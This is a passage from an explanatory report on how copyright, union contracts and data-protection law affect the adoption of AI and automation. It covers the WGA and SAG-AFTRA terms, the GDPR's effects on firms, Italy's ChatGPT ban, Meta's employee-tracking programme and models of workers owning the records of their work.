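This matters most for pay. A studio that gives a writer an AI-made screenplay to rewrite must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts with no assigned material. Without this clause, it might have paid only the lower rewrite fee. The AI draft also can't reduce the writer's screen credit. The contract forbids publishing AI text to evade the clause, because a studio could otherwise have published the text first and called it source material, as it would with a novel.

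Under the adoption rule given earlier, the clause removes much of what a studio would save by using a machine-written first draft. It helps established writers less, because they usually earn more than the minimum, and a studio can still hire fewer writers if each works faster.

Under the contract, a writer needs the studio's consent to use AI, and the studio may reject a use that could harm the copyright in the script. If the studio consents, the contract treats the whole text as the writer's work, even though the Copyright Office might not. The studio then risks paying full price for a script it only partly owns. According to the Harvard chapter, writers can currently hand in AI text with minimal changes as their own, and clearer law would probably lead studios to monitor how writers work.

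The same chapter argues that the human authorship rule gives writers bargaining power, and that without it they might face "total redundancy". The clause on copyrightability supports the first claim, since studios would not have needed it if they were unconcerned about ownership. But the writers also struck for almost five months, and the strike might have won them the same terms under a different copyright law.

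The contract's article on AI doesn't forbid a studio from filming a script that no writer worked on. Other parts, such as minimum staffing for television, may still require writers, and the lack of copyright in such a script provides some deterrent. A rival could copy the script's plot and dialogue, though not the film itself, because the studio would still hold a copyright in it based on the work of its director, camera crew and editors.

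In 2026 the Guild accepted a new contract that runs to May 2030 and keeps these terms. The contract adds a requirement that a studio notify the Guild if it is paid to let an unaffiliated company train a public, commercial AI system on covered scripts (WGA, 2026). The Guild can then ask to discuss the deal, including any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay them. A studio doesn't have to notify the Guild when it trains a model for its own use.

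### Actors and directors

Copyright helps actors less. If a studio replaces one actor with a computer-generated character, human writers, directors and editors still make the rest of the film, so the studio still has a valuable copyright. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has therefore tried to make replacing actors expensive.

Its 2025 contract for commercials does this by setting a fee. According to DLA Piper (2025), an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside a human one in a leading on-camera role must pay one and a half times the minimum session fee for a person, plus pension and health contributions. The advertiser can still save on travel, studio time and retakes.

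Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to ask film studios in 2026 to pay an actor's normal wage into a compensation fund whenever they used a synthetic performer. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused because they considered such performers still hypothetical. The fund would have resembled the one that James Petrillo won for musicians in the 1940s, but studios would have paid into it at a far higher rate.

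Studios and the actors' union agreed on a test for using synthetic performers. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". Before doing so, they must notify the union and bargain. If a studio breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage an actor would have earned.

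The contract does not define "significant additional value", but a studio must show that the synthetic performer adds something that a digital replica of a real actor could not. This narrows the studio's options, because a replica requires a real person's consent and pay. The test also lets a studio use less of an actor's time, because the contract can treat a replica as a human performance.

The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that bargaining and arbitration would take roughly a month. Because the delay is about the same for any role, a studio probably wouldn't go through it to replace an actor with two lines, but might do so for a character who appears in every scene of an expensive series. The clause should therefore protect small parts best, provided that studios comply and the union can detect violations.

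Another clause bars studios from using replicas during a strike when the actor's consent is required and the actor could refuse to work. Without this clause, studios could have relied on stored replicas, much as record companies relied on recordings they stockpiled before the 1942 ban. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, according to Screen Daily (2026).

The directors' union took a third approach. According to the DGA (2026), its agreement retains a 2023 promise that a person will do its members' work, gives the director control over AI-generated footage, and has employers pay for training in new skills. The director's control may also suit the studios, because a director who selects, cuts and arranges AI footage makes the kind of human choices that copyright requires.

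### How firms avoid the loss

Firms can hide how much of a work a machine made. Copyright begins when an author creates a work, without an application, and for most works nobody checks whether a human made them. Applicants for copyright registration in the United States must disclose AI-made material, but the Copyright Office relies largely on what they tell it. The Office learned from social media that an artist had used the image generator Midjourney to make a comic book it had already registered. In 2023 it limited the registration to her text and her arrangement of the pictures.

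Many firms also don't need to own the output. A software company that runs its code on its own servers can keep it secret, as the Swiss watchmakers did with their methods. An advertiser or news site earns most of its money before a copier can do much harm. A trademark can protect a character that serves as a brand. A contract can forbid customers from passing on what they bought, though it does not bind strangers who find a copy.

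In Yang and Zhang's model of the market for creative work, described in the previous section, giving AI output stronger copyright could slow the development of AI and reduce social welfare. This contradicts the simple prediction that denying ownership holds AI back. The result is theoretical and does not measure hiring by studios or publishers.

Counting Hollywood writers' jobs before and after 2023 would not isolate the rule's effect either. In its summary of its new contract, the Guild attributes the drop in jobs to a contraction of the industry (WGA, 2026). The human authorship rule also applied throughout, so there is no earlier period without it for comparison. If the UK drops its protection for computer-generated works, researchers will have a change in the law to study, but the effect may be too small to detect because few people have relied on that protection.

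### Proofs and proteins

AI systems now prove open mathematical theorems, but requiring a human author or inventor makes almost no difference to this work. Nobody can patent or copyright a theorem, whoever proves it, and copyright in a mathematical paper covers only the wording. Mathematicians have long worked for salaries, prizes and reputation. A useful algorithm that comes out of a proof can sometimes be patented, but the limits on software patents may prevent this even when a human did all the work.

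Proteins are different because a company can patent a new one and may need the patent to justify years of clinical trials. *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), a decision the Patent Office cites in its guidance, shows the difficulty. A drug company's scientists had the idea of treating HIV with a compound called AZT, and government scientists showed in tests that it worked against the virus. The court held that the company's scientists had conceived most of the disputed inventions before they saw the results, so the government scientists were not co-inventors of those.

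Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system for proteins that will attach to a virus, then makes and tests its suggestions. Much like the government scientists, the staff had a goal and ran the tests, but the structure came from the AI system. On a strict reading, nobody conceived the protein, so nobody can patent it. A more generous reading is possible because the guidance allows AI to "generate ideas" while remaining a tool, and courts have accepted that a chemist sometimes conceives a compound only when making and identifying it. The guidance does not specify which reading applies when the AI system did nearly all the design.

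The Patent Office presumes that the named inventors are the true ones, so it will probably grant many patents on drugs designed with AI. The risk comes later, if the drug succeeds and a competitor sued for copying it argues that no human invented it. The competitor's lawyers could then demand the laboratory's records, including its exchanges with the AI system. Laboratories therefore have good reason to have a scientist choose the binding site, alter the sequences and record the reasons. This changes how scientists work with the AI system, but doesn't necessarily require many of them.

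A company can also claim a patent on something its staff clearly conceived, such as a dose or a way of treating a disease. US law delays approval of close copies of a new biological medicine, such as a protein drug, for twelve years after the original reaches the market, even if a machine did almost all the design.

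## Data-protection law and workers' claims to records of their own work

Copyright covers few of the records that people produce as they work, such as recorded calls, mouse clicks and patient notes, and employers usually own those that copyright does cover. Data-protection law still applies to many of these records because they identify people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of a firm's worldwide turnover.

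The GDPR's first article states two aims, to protect people's rights over their personal data and to let that data move freely within the EU. Neither concerns jobs, so the law's general effect on automation is incidental. Article 22 comes closer to deliberately limiting automation. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious consequences, such as a loan refusal. There are exceptions, but even then the person can usually ask for a human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automatic score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The rule keeps some people involved in lending and recruitment, but its purpose is to protect applicants, and a bank may satisfy it by replacing many loan officers with a few reviewers.

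### What the GDPR did to data, start-ups and apps

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, compares European firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR, using seven years of a large cloud-computing provider's records of its customers' data storage and computing purchases. The European firms cut their data storage by 26 percent and their computing by 15 percent relative to the American ones. On average, they behaved as if the law had raised the price of data by about 20 percent.

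Under the adoption rule given earlier, a rise of that size has little effect on whether firms adopt most machines. If data makes up a tenth of the $6 running cost in the earlier example, the law would add 12 cents to the cost of each task, and a firm would need about 773,000 tasks instead of 750,000 before the machine paid for itself. The effect would be much larger for a product that consists mainly of personal data. Some of the missing 26 percent may also be data that firms had stored and never used, in which case deleting it would have done them little harm.

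In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital in the EU and the United States. They estimated that the GDPR cut the number of weekly deals by 17.6 percent and the money raised in an average deal by 39.6 percent. They had only a few months of data after the law took effect, and some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce it. As in Lerner and Rafert's study of cloud computing, the comparison also double-counts any money that moves from Europe to the United States. But American start-ups with European customers had to comply too, which would make the gap understate the law's effect.

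The largest estimates come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Most apps that leave a store had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so halving the number of new apps also loses some successful ones. Using a model, they estimate that users lost about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run. Because the law applies to any app with European users, there was no unaffected group for comparison, so the estimate may include the effects of other changes to the store in 2018.

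The GDPR also helped some large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside companies that supply more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share.

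None of these studies counts machines or the workers they replaced. They show that privacy law made data more expensive and start-ups scarcer, which would slow some automation, but the apps that never appeared may not have automated any work. Meta's case offers better evidence of a delay to AI. In June 2024 the company paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's data regulator objected. Meta began the training in May 2025, once European regulators had set out how a developer could justify such training without asking for consent, and it gave users a form for refusing. The law delayed Meta's use of these posts by about eleven months, and the company released new models in the meantime.

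### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT in the country. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train the system. OpenAI restored the service in late April, after responding to the authority's concerns.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is useful to economists because it came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the economy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues stress in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the data-protection authority was enforcing privacy law, not responding to lobbyists from professions that ChatGPT threatened. Comparing Italy with its neighbours should therefore show what people lost when they could no longer use the chatbot.

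*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the output of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in the four working days before and after Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The users were in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. The ban had no clear overall effect on how much the Italian users produced, except that they closed fewer "issues", which are reported problems waiting for a fix. The chance of closing an issue on a given day, which averages only 1.4 percent, fell by almost half a percentage point.

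Less experienced programmers did better while ChatGPT was banned. The share who produced anything on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users missed the errors 39 percent of the time. Models have since improved a lot, so a similar ban now could hurt beginners.

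The result is also fragile. In the first version of their study, released within weeks of the ban and covering about 8,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian output fell by around half for two working days. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the same ban to study 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal and concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 percent, with beginners gaining most. The studies differ in their control countries and measures of output, and chance could easily affect results from an eight-day window just before Easter.

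Italians could also get round the ban. In the days after it, searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and use of the anonymous network Tor both jumped. Many companies forbid such workarounds on office computers, so the ban probably affected people at work more than people at home. GitHub's AI coding assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, also kept working.

Studies of finance found clearer losses. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu and colleagues, estimated that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed on the stock market by about 8.7 percent, according to a summary by the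 investment firm Mirova. That seems far too large an effect for a few weeks without a four-month-old chatbot. If the estimate is right, investors were probably pricing in the risk that Italy would restrict AI for years, which did not happen.

### How records of work become training data

Privacy regulators acted on behalf of the people whose data OpenAI had collected. Some economists and lawyers now propose using data rights to give workers a say when an employer trains AI on what they do.

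Much of what makes someone good at a job is never written in a manual. A call-centre agent learns which phrases calm an angry customer and which faults to check first. A firm used to have the use of such knowledge only while it employed the person who had it. Now it can record the agent's calls, mark which ones ended well and train a language model to reply like the best agents. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied one such system, which suggested replies to about 5,000 customer-support agents. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, and by about twice that for the newest and least skilled. The best agents gained almost nothing, although the system had learned from conversations like theirs.

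Software can also learn from records of other jobs. It can record an employee filing an expense report, click by click, and then repeat the steps. New York University trained a medical model on ten years of patient notes written by doctors and nurses at its hospitals. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which about 90 percent of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way. Three-quarters collected data by doing so, and nine in ten of those gave workers no way to opt out.

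According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta told its American staff in April 2026 that new software would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and occasionally take screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to do office work on a computer, as its models still struggled with simple tasks such as using drop-down menus. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

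When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* adds that employees could in effect opt out by moving to Europe, where privacy and labour law kept Meta from using the tool. A law professor told Reuters that federal law does not limit the surveillance of American workers and that state laws at most require employers to disclose it.

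More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that Meta would use it to replace them. In June the company let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Later that month an engineer found that staff across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta stopped the programme (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). It was still suspended in September, and Meta said that taking part would be optional if it returned (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). The company has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

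Keystrokes of this kind mostly teach a model how people use computers in general, so they threaten a particular person's job less directly than recordings of a top sales agent's calls would. But data from thousands of people using menus helps to build agents that can work in any office, including those where no staff were recorded.

### What workers do when they find out

Employees might hide what they know if they realized that their records could train a replacement. Cullen and colleagues tested this in early 2025 with an online experiment on 1,039 full-time American workers. Half watched a two-minute video about tasks that AI can do at work. The other half watched a similar video which explained that AI can learn those tasks from recordings of employees. Both groups then answered the same questions about sharing their skills with their employer.

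The second group was less willing to share. Its score on an index of five kinds of refusal, such as declining to document one's work or to accept more monitoring, was 35 percent higher. Only one of the five differences is statistically significant on its own, though three others come close. People in the second group were also somewhat more likely to say they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance.

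Because what people say in a survey may not match what they do at work, Cullen and colleagues also asked about a job that all the participants really did, answering paid surveys. Most people agreed to let the researchers use that day's answers to build an AI that responds to surveys, and the second video lowered the share by only about 3 percent. Participants who had seen the video asked for about $13 more than those who had not to complete a 100-minute follow-up that would train such an AI. When the researchers reminded people that others might do it for less, the difference shrank to $4. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but the drop fits the idea that workers who compete with one another can't charge much for their data.

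Half of those who saw the first video agreed that an employer who pays for work should own its by-products, including recordings, and 14 percent disagreed. The second video roughly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from about 6 percent. Its viewers then considered three proposed rules. Either 64 or 70 percent wanted each worker to own and sell their own data (the draft gives both figures). About 46 percent supported a ban on using work data for AI, and the same share supported joint ownership by all the workers in a role. Most would not have accepted a pay cut to get any of the three.

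### Why owning your own records may not help

Cullen and colleagues then built a model in which the most popular rule can leave every worker worse off. It covers one firm and several workers over two years. A worker's output equals the knowledge she shows on the job. Workers can hide knowledge, for instance by keeping files off shared drives, but this takes effort. After the first year, the firm trains an AI on whatever the workers showed. The firm can't write a contract for knowledge it hasn't yet seen, and it can't commit this year to next year's pay.

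A worker's pay is a fixed share, γ, of what the firm gains by reaching a deal with her:

wage = γ × (output with the deal − output without it)

Without AI, a worker who produces θ earns γθ, because the firm gets nothing from her post unless they reach a deal. If the firm owns an AI that could produce α in her post, her wage falls to γ(θ − α), or to zero if the AI would produce more than she does.

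Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara answer customers' questions. Each produces $100,000 a year, and γ is one half. They know the same things, so records from any one of them train the AI as well as records from all three. The table gives each person's second-year wage if everyone has shared what they know, first when the AI can do $60,000 worth of work in each job and then when it can do $120,000.

| Who controls the records | AI worth $60,000 a post | AI worth $120,000 a post |
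|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because recording is banned | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The firm | $20,000 | nothing |
| Each worker separately | $20,000 | nothing |
| The three workers together | $50,000 | $60,000 |

Separate ownership does no better than ownership by the firm. If Ann refuses to sell, the firm loses her work and her records, but the AI can learn the same things from Ben's and Cara's records and still do $60,000 of her work. A deal with Ann is therefore worth only the remaining $40,000, and she gets half of that. Ben and Cara are in the same position. Each worker who sells weakens the others' bargaining position and has no reason to take that into account.

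If the three workers bargain as one, a refusal leaves the firm with no staff and no trained AI. A deal is then worth the whole $300,000 that they produce, and they get half of it, or $50,000 each. With the better AI, the total rises to $360,000 and each worker gets $60,000. The firm then keeps $60,000 a post, compared with $50,000 if it had no AI, though it would keep more if it owned the records itself.

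The result depends on how much the workers' knowledge overlaps. Suppose instead that each person's records taught the AI something different and added $100,000 to its value in every post. The AI would then be worth $300,000 a post. If Ann refused, its value would fall by $100,000 in each of the three posts, so she could bargain for $150,000 on her own, as much as she would get through a union. Most jobs in which a firm can collect thousands of similar recordings are closer to the first case, where the workers' knowledge overlaps.

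The table assumes that nobody hid any knowledge, but workers who know that the firm owns the records may have good reason to hide it. If workers lose nothing by hiding it and every worker's records improve the AI a little, nobody shows any knowledge in the first year. The firm gets no output and no AI, and everyone is worse off than if recording had been impossible. Hiding knowledge is less attractive when colleagues reveal theirs, because the AI will learn from them anyway. In the example, Ann gains nothing by hiding what Ben and Cara reveal.

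In the model, workers who own the records of their work, individually or collectively, have no reason to hide what they know, so the firm gets the best AI the records can produce. When the employer owns the records, as under the present system, automation can slow once workers realize how the records are used. Only a ban on recording prevents automation. Like the model by Luo and colleagues, in which paying creators sped up their replacement, this one suggests that a right to payment need not protect jobs from automation.

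The case for joint ownership is weaker in practice than in the model, where the firm can get training data only from its own staff. If a software company sells an equally good assistant that it trained on another firm's call centre, Ann, Ben and Cara lose bargaining power even as a union. With the weaker AI, the firm could do $180,000 of work without them, so a deal would be worth $120,000, and each would earn $20,000 again. Workers at one firm would undercut workers at another, just as Ben and Cara undercut Ann. An industry-wide union could prevent that unless the supplier used recordings from abroad. Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that the best workers may quarrel with the rest over how to divide the money.

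### The case for protecting expertise, and an objection

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want the law to discourage what they call expertise theft. The term covers both scraping books and pictures from the web and training AI on a firm's own staff. They write that "few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them", yet experts do this when their work is recorded to train AI. They would give workers some ownership of their capabilities, which they argue would also preserve the reason to learn a skill. They do not say whether each worker or a group should hold the right, though the outcome in the model by Cullen and colleagues depends on this.

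Acemoglu and colleagues argue more broadly that firms automate too much, or automate the wrong tasks, because some of what a firm saves is a transfer from its workers. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, perhaps because her firm is very profitable and shares some of its profit with staff. A machine that does her work for $25 an hour saves the firm $5. But the economy spends $25 to free up labour worth $20, so it loses $5, and the worker loses $10. They cite evidence that firms do aim automation at well-paid tasks like hers. A worker's right over recordings of her work would make such a machine more expensive and might stop it. It would also stop some worthwhile machines, because it would make them more expensive too.

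The economist Joshua Gans finds the programme proposed by Acemoglu and colleagues confused. They favour technology that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans replies that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an expert's abilities will lower the price of those abilities. Schools did the same by teaching everyone to read and write, skills that had once benefited a few, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Gans suspects that "preventing expertise theft" simply means stronger copyright enforcement, and he complains that most of the proposed policies have no clear connection to a market failure.

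The customer-support study gives Gans some support. New and less skilled agents gained most from a system that had learned from good agents' conversations. If the best agents could have blocked it, they would have protected their advantage at the expense of customers and of colleagues who presumably earned less. Gans's objection that no market failure has been identified is weaker for records of work. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, the firm can't make a binding promise about next year's pay, workers hide what they know, and both sides can lose. A contract or a law could fix that problem, but it is a stronger argument for paying the experts than for letting them refuse the use of their records.

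### What workers can claim now

American law leaves most control over records of work to employers. Courts have traditionally let people take their general skills to a new employer, but the old employer keeps any recording of those skills. Cullen and colleagues note that state privacy laws often exclude data created at work. California's consumer privacy law is an exception. Since 2023 it has let employees of larger firms see the personal data their employer holds and, with many exceptions, have it deleted. The law doesn't entitle them to payment when the employer trains AI on that data.

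California also has a law that deals directly with replacing workers. Since January 2025, a contract that lets a company use a digital copy of someone's voice or likeness to replace work the person would have done has been unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the person negotiated without a lawyer or a union. Because the law covers only voice and likeness, it doesn't protect an accountant whose method a model has learned.

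European workers have stronger protection against recording. Reuters reports that German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and that Italy forbids electronic monitoring of employees' productivity. Under the GDPR, employers can rarely rely on staff consent, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their boss. Employers usually need another justification, which workers can challenge. A 2024 EU directive bans automated systems from processing data on the emotional state or private conversations of people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

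Germany comes closest to the collective control that Cullen and colleagues recommend. An elected works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can therefore bargain over whether recordings may be used to train AI. But its power covers monitoring and doesn't give staff a share of the income from the AI. A council can also do little about a system already trained on data from another employer's staff.

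Union contracts fill a few of the gaps. Hollywood union contracts limit some uses of members' performances and scripts, and the Teamsters' 2023 contract with the delivery company UPS bars it from filming drivers in their cabs. The Teamsters were mainly worried about surveillance and discipline, but the ban also prevents UPS from using such footage to train AI. These terms cover few people, because only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and the share is much lower in private offices.

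Without a union, an optional programme like the one Meta is considering works much like a system in which each worker owns their own records and gives them up for nothing. Anyone may refuse, but a refusal changes little if enough colleagues agree. The 1,800 people who signed the petition were a little over 2 percent of Meta's workforce before the spring layoffs, and the other employees' clicks would probably have taught a model to use a drop-down menu just as well.
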